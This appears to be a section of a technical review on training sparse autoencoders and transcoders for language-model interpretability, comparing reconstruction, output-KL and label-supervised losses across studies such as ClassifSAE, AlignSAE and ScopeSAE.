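In a second part of the test, Braun and colleagues kept only the layer-6 latents with the largest effect on verb choice and replaced the rest with their average values. The pure end-to-end SAE needed comparatively few latents to reach a high score, while the SAE trained with the downstream term needed about as many as the local one. Adding the downstream term brought later activations closer to the original model's, but on this task it also seems to have spread the relevant information over more latents than the output loss alone did.

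Steering is another test that differs from the training loss. Kaneko and colleagues changed the latents associated with positive or negative sentiment until the output had shifted by the same KL divergence for every method, then measured how much the sentiment of the generated text changed. In GPT-2 Large, a classifier's probability of positive sentiment moved by 0.162 with the TopK SAE and 0.174 with the end-to-end SAE. This improvement is about 7%, compared with 71% on the same model for causal importance, which is closer to the end-to-end SAE's training loss. The Goodhart objection would lead us to expect this difference.

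*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains transcoders for every MLP layer on the KL divergence of the model's output. In one version, each transcoder reads the original model's activations, and in another, it reads activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The paper tests every version under both conditions, and also with only one MLP replaced at a time. Transcoders that copied each MLP's computation exactly would do about equally well in all three tests, while transcoders that had learned to compensate for one another's errors should do worse when used one at a time.

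## Adding an output loss only at the end of training

An SAE can get most of the benefit of an output loss without using it from the start. Karvonen trains on squared error alone for most of the run and adds the KL divergence of the model's output only for the last 25 million tokens. Adding the loss late saves a lot of computation. It also helps show what an output loss does, because the SAE has already learned its latents by then.

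### Balancing the two losses

During fine-tuning, the loss is the average of the squared error and a rescaled KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\hat{x}), f(x)\big)\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output distribution that the remaining layers compute from the activation $x$, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. This loss includes the squared error at the SAE's own layer, which Braun and colleagues' end-to-end losses omit.

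The training code recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch. Suppose one batch has a squared error of 100 and a KL divergence of 0.2. Then $\alpha$ is 500, the weighted KL term equals 100, and the total loss is 100, the same as with squared error alone. If the next batch has a squared error of 90 and a KL divergence of 0.3, $\alpha$ falls to 300 and the total loss is 90.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use this rule for a few of the SAEs they trained on Google's Gemma 3 models, and specify that the gradient treats $\alpha$ as a constant. Otherwise the KL term would always equal the squared error, and its gradient would add nothing new. With $\alpha$ held at 500, lowering either the KL divergence or the squared error by 1% reduces the loss by 0.5. McDougall and colleagues also add a setting that adjusts the KL term's weight, but do not report separate results for the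 fine-tuned SAEs.

Keeping the total constant matters most for ReLU SAEs, which also have an L1 penalty. A penalty of 30 on the first batch, for example, would be balanced by a reconstruction loss of 100, but it would overwhelm an unscaled KL divergence of 0.2 and switch off most of the latents. No single fixed weight would solve this, because Karvonen found that the ratio between the two losses ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, layer and activation scaling. Even with the rule, L0 drifted somewhat, so Karvonen also adjusted the L1 penalty by 0.1% at each step to keep L0 near its target.

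### Results on Gemma and Pythia

Karvonen tested the recipe on Gemma-2-2B, using TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and *K* set to 20, 40, 80 or 160, and on Pythia-160M, using about 16,000 latents and *K* = 80. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens. One group used squared error for the first 475 million tokens and the combined loss for the last 25 million, while the end-to-end group used the combined loss throughout.

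Fine-tuning reduced the cross-entropy increase by 20–50%, so an SAE that had raised the loss by 0.10 would now raise it by 0.05 to 0.08. On Pythia, and on Gemma at every setting except *K* = 20, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or slightly beat the end-to-end ones in about half the time.

At *K* = 20, the fine-tuned SAE did worse and had not finished converging. Karvonen suggests that it needed more tokens or a different learning rate. Perhaps a very sparse code also has to omit so much that the choice of directions matters more, and a short fine-tune cannot easily change them. At *K* = 160, squared error alone did about as well as the combined loss used throughout training, though fine-tuning still improved on it.

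Including the squared-error term doesn't seem to reduce output agreement. When Karvonen fine-tuned an SAE on KL divergence alone, its cross-entropy on new text was almost the same as with the combined loss, but its squared error was much worse. So at this stage of training, an SAE can match the output better without losing reconstruction accuracy.

The savings can be much larger than half, because an output loss requires more computation in the language model. Karvonen considers training six SAEs at a middle layer. The output loss needs two forward passes and a backward pass, about four times the computation of one forward pass. Ordinary training can also stop the forward pass at the middle layer, which halves the computation, and reuse the same activations for all six SAEs. The output loss can therefore require 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 times as much computation in the model. Using it for only the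 last 5% of the tokens would lower this to 0.95 + 0.05 × 48, or about 3.4 times. The effect on total training time depends on how large the SAE is relative to the model.

### Several repairs for what may be one error

Another way to improve the output is to adapt the model to a finished SAE. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark add trainable matrices, called adapters, to frozen weight matrices in the model. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices, so it can act along only a few directions. They train the adapters on 15 million tokens to match the original model's output.

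This closed 30–55% of the cross-entropy gap on Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 models of three sizes, and it worked better on the larger models. It also helped when several SAEs replaced activations at once, as in some circuit studies. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the cross-entropy from 7.83 to 2.78.

The adapters brought later activations slightly closer to those of the original model, whereas Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the pure output loss moved them further away. KL divergence can therefore fall without the model taking a different path through the later layers. But the distance is an average, so some intermediate steps could still be wrong, and the loss got worse on 37% of tokens.

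Karvonen compared several repairs on one TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than training adapters throughout the model, and much better than training adapters only after the SAE. Two simpler repairs left the SAE and the model unchanged and corrected the reconstruction before passing it on. One added a low-rank linear function of the reconstruction, and the other added the output of a small neural network. Each achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the SAE, but they gave almost no further improvement on an SAE that was already fine-tuned.

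The colour example shows how different repairs can overlap. The SAE turned the activation (2, 0.3) into (2, 0), so the next layer computed 2 and 0 instead of 2 and 3. Any of these changes restores the output of 5:

| What changes | How | What the next layer computes |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE | The red direction tilts from (1, 0) to (1, 0.15) | 2 and 3 |
| The reconstruction | An adapter adds 0.15 times the first number to the second | 2 and 3 |
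| The next layer | An adapter adds 1.5 times the first number to the second intermediate value | 2 and 3 |

Any one of these repairs leaves nothing for the others to correct. Squared error would also favour tilting the red direction, but only weakly. All the repairs infer the second number from red instead of giving it its own latent, so they would also output 5 for the activation (2, −0.3), where the original model outputs −1. Such a repair helps on average only if the active latents predict the missing number fairly well.

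Karvonen concludes that training on squared error leaves a common error that is easy to correct. The best evidence is that a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. A rank-2 change to the decoder can shift every dictionary direction, but all the shifts lie in the same two-dimensional plane, so it cannot redirect thousands of latents to thousands of new features.

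Combining the repairs gains less than the sum of their separate gains, but this is weaker evidence for a single error. Fine-tuning the whole SAE changes hundreds of millions of weights, so it could already have fixed several unrelated errors that the small adapters would otherwise have fixed. We also don't know what the error is. But in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, adapting just the next layer achieved 88% of the gain from adapting all later layers, which suggests that the correction is fairly simple.

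### New features or adjusted ones

If fine-tuning found new features, latents would have to start responding to different things. Karvonen checked this indirectly by measuring the cosine similarity between each latent's weights before and after fine-tuning. The decoder weights changed more than the encoder weights in the TopK SAEs, at both 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and in the larger ReLU SAE. In the smaller ReLU SAE, the encoder weights changed more.

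In three of the four SAEs, therefore, fine-tuning mainly changed what existing latents add to the reconstruction, rather than when they activate. However, Karvonen plotted only the middle half of the similarities, which would hide a small group of latents that changed completely. A small change in encoder weights can also change which latents TopK selects. Because the fine-tuning was short and used a low learning rate, large changes were also unlikely.

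*ScopeSAE* froze the encoder of a finished SAE and fine-tuned only the decoder on KL divergence and squared error, so every latent still activated on the same inputs with the same values. The KL divergence nevertheless fell by 80%, which shows that a large gain in behavioural faithfulness does not require new latents. This SAE takes its activation from a different layer for each token, and it had more room to improve than an ordinary TopK SAE because it started with more than four times the KL divergence.

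The same is true of the model's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B. This reconstructed the layer's output worse than predicting the average would, and it changed the model's output a lot. They then trained one linear map to correct the result, using both KL divergence and squared error. The KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, but the reconstruction error remained much higher. The map did not change any neuron's activation, so the lower KL divergence did not come from new features.

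If fine-tuning changes what latents represent, they should become better or worse at detecting labelled concepts. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, applied the method to transcoders for SmolLM2-135M, a small open model. They tested how well a few latents could detect concepts at four layers, with three random seeds. At three layers, the average score changed by 0.3 points or less. At the other, it rose from 64.7 to 66.4, which is within the variation between seeds.

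These experiments suggest that a short fine-tune mostly adjusts latents already learned with squared error. They provide less evidence about an output loss used throughout training, which can influence the latents before they settle.

### Mixed results on SAEBench

To see whether fine-tuning makes SAEs more useful, Karvonen took SAEs for Gemma-2-2B from SAEBench's own collection, fine-tuned them on 15 million tokens and ran the benchmark again. Besides detecting concepts, the benchmark tests whether changing a few latents has the intended effect and no other:

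- RAVEL tries to change one fact in the model's output, such as a city's location, without changing related facts, such as the language spoken there.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) scores the kind of repair that Marks and colleagues made to their profession classifier. If removing the latents most associated with gender raises accuracy on profession from 60% to 81%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 95%, the score is 21/35, or 0.6.
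- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse. If its accuracy falls by 20 points and the others fall by 5 on average, that class contributes 0.15.

The results depended on the type of SAE. This table shows the direction of the change relative to training on squared error alone. The last column covers the TopK SAEs from the earlier comparison, which were trained with the combined loss throughout.

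| Test | ReLU, fine-tuned | TopK, fine-tuned | TopK, combined loss throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| SCR | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| TPP | Lower | Higher | Lower |

The ReLU SAEs also became much better at detecting concepts with few latents. The TopK SAEs showed smaller, less consistent changes and got worse on a test of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from the model. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs changed more because they reconstruct activations less accurately to begin with, and because the L1 penalty shrinks their latents' values. An output loss could correct both problems, but this would not explain why their SCR and TPP scores fell.

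Scores on these tests can also change when the dictionary stays the same. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEBench results for one frozen TopK SAE before and after adapting the model. Adaptation raised the TPP score from 0.039 to 0.085 when the test removed 20 latents. The score for the best single-latent classifiers rose from 0.732 to 0.760, while interpretability and absorption barely changed. The adapters also covered layers before the SAE, so they could change its input activations. An improvement on SAEBench is therefore not enough to show that the dictionary's directions are better.

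Karvonen hoped that fine-tuning would help with circuit tracing by making the reconstruction error less influential, but did not test this.

### Why training on the output throughout scored lower

The SAEs trained with the combined loss throughout did notably worse on RAVEL, SCR, TPP and the absorption test, even though their cross-entropy was similar to that of the fine-tuned SAEs. Karvonen notes that they may have learned quite different features that preserve the output about equally well. If so, the squared error term at the SAE's own layer was not enough to determine which features it learned.

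One possible explanation is the order of the training data. Ordinary training can shuffle activations from many texts so that each batch contains unrelated tokens, but an output loss needs whole sequences, in which neighbouring tokens are similar. Karvonen suspected that these correlations harmed the SAEs and tested this by fine-tuning TopK SAEs with 2 or 32 sequences per batch, but the SAEBench scores hardly differed.

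This check covered only 25 million tokens of fine-tuning, so it cannot rule out a larger effect over 500 million. The run with larger batches also had about 760 updates instead of 12,200, so batch variety was not the only difference between the runs. The original comparison gives a better reason to doubt that correlated data explains the gap. Karvonen trained all of those SAEs, including the ones that used only squared error, on the same unshuffled data, one sequence at a time. Correlated data could therefore explain the gap only if it does more harm under an output loss than under squared error.

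The other explanation is that the tests give higher scores to less faithful dictionaries. SAEBench rewards latents that separate concepts people have chosen, such as gender and profession, but the model's real features may be more entangled. Karvonen points out that SAEs trained on the model's output could then be more faithful to it and still score lower.

This is possible, and it is a good reason not to treat SAEBench as a measure of mechanistic faithfulness. But a dictionary with arbitrary directions would also score badly, so the low scores are not evidence that these SAEs are more faithful. The RAVEL result is some evidence against their faithfulness, because RAVEL measures changes in the model's own answers rather than in a classifier trained by researchers. However, people choose which facts RAVEL tests for separate changes, and the model may not store those facts separately.

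Comparing dictionaries trained with the combined loss from different random seeds would help to distinguish these possibilities. Braun and colleagues made this comparison for their two end-to-end losses, but the combined loss adds a different constraint, at the SAE's own layer, so their results do not establish whether its latents would reappear across seeds.

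## Training with labels or a task loss

An output loss scores a dictionary against the model's own behaviour. A label loss may score it against something else, depending on where the label comes from. Some methods use the class the model predicted. Others use labels from a person or a dataset, as Mairal and colleagues did with handwritten digits, or the actual next token in the text, as Tamkin and colleagues did for their codebook networks.

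All these labels agree when the model is right. When the model is wrong, training on its own prediction rewards the dictionary for reproducing the mistake, while any other label rewards the dictionary for correcting it.

### A better classifier can be a worse description

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with 90% accuracy. Researchers train a dictionary together with a small classifier, called a head, on the correct answers, and the head reaches 97% accuracy. The model and the head disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so how often they agree depends on how many of their errors fall on the same inputs.

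| How the errors overlap | Both right | Only the model right | Only the head right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes all the head's errors too | 90 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 93% |
| The errors are independent | 87.3 | 2.7 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 87.6% |
| They share no errors | 87 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 87% |

Agreement is therefore between 87% and 93%, and even a head that always gave the correct label would agree with the model on only 90% of inputs. A second head, trained on the model's own answers, might reproduce 95% of them. Its accuracy could be as low as 85%, but it would still match the model more often than the first head, which agrees with the model on at most 93% of inputs.

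Real models can be much less accurate than this. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B matched the dataset's labels on only 65.2% of tweets when classifying them as positive, negative or neutral. A head that matched every dataset label would disagree with the model on more than a third of the tweets.

Using the model's own predictions avoids this problem. But a head may still rely on information that the later layers ignore, so one also has to run those layers on the reconstruction.

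### ClassifSAE

Le Bail and colleagues do both in ClassifSAE, a method for models that already classify text. They take one activation per sentence, at the token whose final state the model uses to choose the class. A TopK SAE with 10 active latents encodes it. They reserve some of the latents, $z_{\mathrm{class}}$, for the task, and a single linear layer $g$ tries to predict the model's answer $\hat y$ from those latents alone. The remaining latents only help with reconstruction. The full loss is

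$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TopK}} + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(z_{\mathrm{class}}),\hat y\big) + \lambda_3\sum_j\sum_{i\notin\mathcal{I}_j}|z_i^j|$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction loss, the second is the cross-entropy of the head, and the third is an activation-rate penalty. For each latent $j$, the set $\mathcal{I}_j$ contains the 10% of sentences in the batch that activate it most strongly, and the penalty adds up the latent's values on all the others. With a batch of 500 sentences, a latent can activate on 50 without penalty. If it activates on 60, and the ten weakest values are 0.2 each, its penalty is 2.

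While TopK limits how many latents can activate on each sentence, this penalty limits how many sentences each latent can activate on. Le Bail and colleagues added it because some latents activated on a very large share of the data and were strongly correlated with one another. But it also discourages latents for common properties. About half of the film reviews in IMDB, one of the four test datasets, are positive, so covering them all without incurring the penalty would take at least five latents.

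The evaluation does not use the head. It sets every latent outside $z_{\mathrm{class}}$ to zero, decodes the remaining latents (up to 20), and passes the reconstruction to the model's later layers. Recovery accuracy is the share of sentences for which the model still gives its original answer. The flip rate measures how often removing one more latent changes the answer, counting only sentences on which that latent was active. Without this restriction, a latent that is active on 2% of sentences and whose removal changes the answer on half of those would score only 1%.

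This test is fair because training never runs the later layers, but it covers only a few of them. In the five generative models, the activation comes from just after the second-to-last block, so only one block and the output layer remain. In BERT and DeBERTa, two older models that read a whole text at once, only the classification head remains. When Le Bail and colleagues moved the dictionary to earlier layers of Pythia-1B, recovery accuracy fell steadily.

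### Causal gains, and where they disappear

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with an ordinary TopK SAE, from which they chose latents afterwards with a logistic classifier. They also ran HI-Concept, a 2024 method by Zhao and colleagues that optimises causal effect directly. During training, HI-Concept removes random groups of concepts, runs the model's later layers and rewards large changes in the prediction. These are the average flip rates over four datasets, as percentages:

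| Model | TopK SAE | ClassifSAE | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.0 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 3.4 | 14.0 | 33.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.0 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.3 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 9.0 | 12.0 | 26.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.6 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 17.6 | 7.3 |

ClassifSAE's latents had several times as much effect as the TopK SAE's in the four smaller models, but showed little or no gain in Mistral and Llama. The TopK SAE had the higher flip rate in eight of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and six of those eight involved the three largest models. Every result comes from a single random seed, so some of these reversals may be noise.

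Some of the TopK SAE's wins are also misleading. On sentiment in tweets, its latents flipped Llama's answer 28.8% of the time, against 19.7% for ClassifSAE. But its reconstruction preserved only 70.5% of Llama's original answers, against about 93% for ClassifSAE. A reconstruction this poor may leave many sentences close to the boundary between classes, where removing almost any latent would change the answer. Poor reconstruction cannot explain the result for GPT-J on film reviews, where both reconstructions preserved about 99% of the answers and the flip rates were 6.1% for the TopK SAE and 2.1% for ClassifSAE.

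HI-Concept's high flip rates need similar care. On AG News, a dataset of news articles in four classes, each of its 20 concepts for DeBERTa was active on about 26% of articles, so an article had about five active concepts on average. Removing just one changed the answer 81% of the time on average. DeBERTa's decisions may be that fragile, but the flips may also come from how HI-Concept is trained. It rebuilds the activation with a small neural network, and its loss rewards that network for producing something very different whenever a concept is missing. A high flip rate is therefore much weaker evidence for HI-Concept than for ClassifSAE, which did not train on the effect of removing latents.

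HI-Concept preserved the model's answers best, with an average recovery accuracy of 98–100%, compared with 96–98% for ClassifSAE and 89–98% for the TopK SAE. But it was slower, because it has to run part of the model throughout training. On AG News with Llama, it took 84 minutes, compared with 14 for ClassifSAE.

Le Bail and colleagues measured interpretability by using a separate sentence encoder to check whether the sentences that activate a latent resemble one another. ClassifSAE scored higher than the TopK SAE in 24 of the 28 combinations. Three of the four exceptions were on IMDB, where the limit on activation rates is hardest to reconcile with the two broad classes. The score favours latents that track a topic, so it may undervalue a latent for tone or grammar.

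### What the classifier contributes

An ablation on Pythia-1B and AG News switched the classifier and the activation-rate penalty on and off separately. The classifier produced most of the gain in causal effect, and the penalty produced most of the gain in interpretability. Interpretability scores were highest with the penalty alone, so the ablation provides no evidence that label supervision makes latents easier to understand.

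The causal gain may reflect less duplication among ClassifSAE's latents, rather than influential information that the TopK SAE missed. In the same model and dataset, Le Bail and colleagues grouped the latents by class and removed a growing share of each group. Removing the TopK SAE's latents reduced accuracy less at first, but the reduction was about the same for both dictionaries once a whole group was gone. The TopK SAE's latents were apparently just as influential together, but they duplicated one another, so the model did not depend on any single one.

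Le Bail and colleagues do not report how closely the 20-latent reconstructions match the original activations. They argue that recovery accuracy is the better measure because later layers can discard directions that do not matter for the class. That's reasonable for explaining a classification, but we cannot tell from these experiments how much training with labels reduces the reconstructions' fidelity to the original activations.

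An example from ClassifSAE shows the advantage of training on the model's own predictions. Pythia-1B classified a report on Lithuania's Olympic basketball win over the United States as world news instead of sport. Three ClassifSAE latents were active, two associated with sport and one with world events. An attribution method traced the world-events latent to the AFP news agency tag at the start of the report. Training on the dataset's label would reward a dictionary for weakening this latent, even though it seems to explain the model's mistake.

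### Giving each concept its own latent

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, use human labels to decide in advance what certain latents should represent. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer questions about 1,000 invented people, then froze it. Each question was about one of six relations, such as a person's birth city, employer or university. Their SAE has six latents, called slots, reserved for these relations, and 10,000 free latents.

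They first train the SAE on reconstruction and sparsity, then add three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} + \lambda_a\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_c),y_{\mathrm{rel}}\big) + \lambda_\perp\|\mathrm{corr}(z_c,z_r)\|_F^2 + \lambda_v\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(V(z_c)),y_{\mathrm{ans}}\big)$$

Here $z_c$ contains the slots and $z_r$ the free latents. The first added loss makes the slot for the labelled relation the most active. The second penalises correlation between the slots and the free latents, so that the free ones do not carry the same information. The third trains a head $V$ to predict the correct answer, such as the name of the university, from the slots alone.

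At layer 6, the right slot was the most active for every test question in familiar wording and for 91.2% of questions in new wording. This mainly shows that the activation contains the relation in a form that the encoder can read. To test whether the slots affect GPT-2, Yang and colleagues added a different slot's direction to the activation and checked whether the answer changed to match. For a question about someone's birth date, adding the university direction should make GPT-2 name that person's university. At the best strength, this worked 84.7% of the time according to the paper's tables, but 94.8% according to its abstract.

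This is quite strong evidence of a causal effect. The university direction is the same for all 1,000 people, so it cannot contain the answer for any of them. GPT-2 still has to produce the right university for each person. Even when the swap failed, GPT-2 usually gave the right type of answer, such as a wrong university rather than a date.

The ablations show how little a slot's accuracy as a detector reveals about its effect on the model:

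| Loss removed | Right slot, new wording | Successful swaps, at the best strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| Relation labels | 16.7% (chance) | 5.3% |
| Decorrelation | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Answer prediction | 17.2% | 72.0% |

Without the decorrelation loss, the slots identified most relations but gave almost no control over the answer. Without the answer loss, they identified relations at close to chance. They could change the answer in most cases, but only at 50 times the usual strength.

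Yang and colleagues also report that an ordinary SAE spreads each relation over hundreds or thousands of latents, while AlignSAE uses about one. But for AlignSAE, their measure covers only the six slots, so the count could never exceed six, however much information about the relation the free latents also carried. They acknowledge that the one-to-one mapping comes from the supervised objective and may not reflect how the model organises its own representations. The swaps don't show whether it does, because they add a direction without testing whether the unmodified model relies on it.

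A second experiment suggests that slots can detect information before the model makes full use of it. GPT-2 had to combine two relations, for example to name the classmate of someone's mentor. During training, the slots' accuracy rose early and levelled off, while the model's accuracy on validation questions stayed low for longer, then jumped. Yang and colleagues think GPT-2 organised the relations internally before it learned to apply them to new questions. A dictionary trained on the relation labels at that earlier stage would describe something present in the activations but explain few of the model's answers.

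### Spreading a class over many latents

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) learns which latents to assign to which classes during training. It uses image embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and the 1,000 class labels of ImageNet. Alongside 16,384 latents, it learns a matrix $M$ in which $M_{ic}$ is close to 1 if latent $i$ is assigned to class $c$. It limits the average number of classes per latent to 40, though individual latents can have more.

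For each image, the score of a class is the share of the active latents that claim it:

$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{\hat k}\sum_i p_i M_{ic}$$

Here $\hat k$ is the number of active latents, and $p_i$ is close to 1 for an active latent and close to 0 for the rest. If four latents are active and three of them claim "Siamese cat", the score for that class is 0.75. The loss for an image with label $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \gamma\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} + \mu\left(-\frac{s_y}{\tau}+\log\sum_c e^{s_c/\tau}\right)$$

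The middle term keeps latents from dying, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the last term separates the classes. The last term trains both the matrix and the encoder. Latents that are active on Siamese cats therefore become associated with that class, and the encoder learns to activate latents already associated with it.

Stępień and colleagues compared three versions of the method with several ordinary SAEs. The table shows the main version and two of the ordinary SAEs. BatchTopK is a form of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch instead of for each input, and ClasSAE uses the same rule. Each code has about 350 to 380 active latents. The last column shows a control in which ClasSAE was trained on randomly permuted labels. TPP is the targeted-removal test from SAEBench.

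| | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 | ClasSAE | ClasSAE, permuted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 97.3% | 89.9% | 93.4% | 97.7% |
| Correct class | 0.2% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 0.1% |
| TPP, 20 latents removed | 0.450 | 0.428 | 0.082 | 0.453 |
| TPP, 600 latents removed | 0.051 | 0.432 | 0.513 | 0.052 |

The real labels made the representation less faithful. They raised the unexplained variance to 6.6%, from 2.7% with BatchTopK, while the permuted labels did not raise it.

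The benefit depends on which ordinary SAE is used for comparison. For the ordinary SAEs, Stępień and colleagues built the matrix of claims after training, from how often each latent was active on each class. An ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty classified images slightly better than the main version of ClasSAE, even though it was trained without labels, but it explained less of the variance. The version of ClasSAE with an L1 penalty reached 79.9% accuracy but explained only 86.4% of the variance.

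The TPP results show that label supervision does not always concentrate a concept in a few latents. Removing 20 latents from ClasSAE hardly affected the target class, while removing 600 worked better than in any of the ordinary SAEs. ClasSAE spreads each class over many latents because its loss rewards having a large share of several hundred active latents indicate the right class. AlignSAE concentrates each relation because its loss rewards making one slot more active than the others.

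These experiments don't run any part of a model after the image embedding, so they can measure fidelity to the embedding and usefulness for classification, but not behavioural faithfulness.

Labels need not reduce fidelity if they cover nearly everything that varies in the data. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained SAEs on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", varying only the subject, verb and object. They added a loss to align latents with every pairing of a word and its position, such as "actor" as the subject. In three language models, these supervised SAEs explained slightly more of the variance than TopK SAEs (99.8% against 97.1% in Qwen3-8B). In three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, they explained slightly less.

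The supervised latents were also better detectors. Zhang and McCoy measured how often a latent was more active on a sentence with its concept than on one without it, and the average was 97–100% for the supervised SAEs and 73–98% for the TopK ones. But the sentences had only 77 possible subjects, 77 objects and 5 verbs, so 159 labels were enough to describe every sentence completely. No list of labels comes close to that for ordinary text, so the trade-off seen with ClasSAE is probably more typical.

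### Better predictions from a less faithful dictionary

A faithful dictionary is easiest to confuse with an accurate one when the label is the true next token, because researchers often use cross-entropy to judge both faithfulness and accuracy. *ScopeSAE*'s reconstructions, for example, lowered the cross-entropy of Llama-3.2-1B by about 0.20, although their KL divergence and squared error were much higher than an ordinary TopK SAE's.

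One might expect a loss on the next token to have caused this, but the training loss contains only the squared reconstruction error. The next token enters earlier, in the choice of activation. For each token, the method scores every candidate layer by

$$s_l = \big\langle\nabla_{h_l}\log p(x_{t+1}),\,h_l\big\rangle$$

where $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$ and $x_{t+1}$ is the next token. This estimates how much the probability of the next token depends on that activation. After normalising the scores, the method takes the activation from the highest-scoring layer, and a single SAE learns to reconstruct the activations selected in this way. At test time, the reconstruction goes back into the layer it came from.

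Using the true next token to choose a layer could leak the answer, so *ScopeSAE* repeats the experiment with the model's top prediction instead. Cross-entropy falls by almost the same amount (0.206 against 0.197), which rules out a leak as the main cause of the drop.

The improvement seems to come from training one SAE on activations from several layers, chosen for their relevance to the prediction. Choosing the layer at test time is not enough, since training a separate SAE for each layer and then choosing among them with the same rule raised cross-entropy by 0.081. A different rule, which removes each layer's contribution and measures the effect, still lowered cross-entropy, by 0.117. A third rule always chose the same early layer, and the improvement disappeared. Training an SAE on randomly chosen layers would help separate the effect of relevance from the effect of mixing layers.

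The dictionary seems to make the model more confident in what it already predicts. The reconstructions lowered cross-entropy by 0.438 when the model's top prediction was correct and raised it by 0.144 when the prediction was wrong. For example, if the dictionary changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2, cross-entropy falls by 0.29 when the first token comes next and rises by 0.69 when the second does. The KL divergence is 0.10 in both cases because it measures how far the output has moved from the original, whichever token comes next.

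If the next token followed the model's probabilities, this change would raise the average cross-entropy by the same 0.10. A dictionary can lower the average only because the model's probabilities do not match the text perfectly, and when it does, it is correcting the model instead of describing it.

The decoder fine-tuning in *ScopeSAE* confirms this. It cut the KL divergence by 80%, and the reconstructions then raised cross-entropy by 0.07, so the earlier improvement in predictions had depended on the difference from the original model.

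### Whether a linear probe would be enough

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a concept from a weighted sum of the activation's values. If researchers already have labels for a concept, they can train a probe in seconds and may not need a dictionary.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes two large evaluations from 2025 that support this objection. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B did no better than those that used the activations directly, even when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and found that four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a model directly, detected them better than an SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning also steered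 the model towards a concept better than an SAE did. In response, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

Both evaluations added the labels after training the SAE, so they do not directly test supervised dictionaries. But the main reason for the result still applies. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code cannot contain information about a concept that the activation lacks. Supervision can reduce how much relevant information the code loses, and a nonlinear encoder may detect some concepts that a linear probe misses. But if the goal is only to detect a concept that people have already named and labelled, the objection seems right.

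The evidence for supervised dictionaries is stronger when the aim is to change the model's behaviour. In the task with two relations, Yang and colleagues also trained a linear probe, which identified the relation almost perfectly. But moving the activation along the probe's weights changed GPT-2's answer to the intended one less often than using AlignSAE's directions did. A probe is trained only to separate the relations, so its weights may point along directions that barely affect the later layers.

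This is one comparison on a small model with templated text. The difference between the average activations for two relations would also require only labels, and it might steer the model better than a probe's weights. Similarly, Le Bail and colleagues did not compare ClassifSAE with a probe on the activation itself.

A dictionary can also divide a class in ways that the labels do not. On AG News, which has four classes, a probe gives four directions, while ClassifSAE gives up to 20, including separate latents for technology companies and cybersecurity. Probes could separate those subtopics only if someone had already labelled them.

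### Whether supervision gives up discovery

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that researchers could not have specified in advance. SAEs did poorly on tasks where the concept was given, such as finding mentions of basketball players or making the model more sycophantic. They did well when the task was to discover the concepts. One such study used SAEs to find which concepts in news headlines predict how many people engage with them, and another used them to find which concepts a model represents while doing addition.

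On this view, supervised dictionaries seem to give up the SAE's main advantage to compete with probes, which are already better. Marks and colleagues argued similarly for unsupervised training.

The objection applies fully to AlignSAE's slots, since someone has to name each relation before training. It applies much less to ClassifSAE, which needs only the model's predicted class and learned a latent that responds to a news-agency tag without supervision for such tags. Similarly, the researchers in the headline study knew the outcome they wanted to explain but not the concepts that would explain it. The task priors in Deshpande's method are a similar compromise, because they specify which predictions matter without naming any latents.

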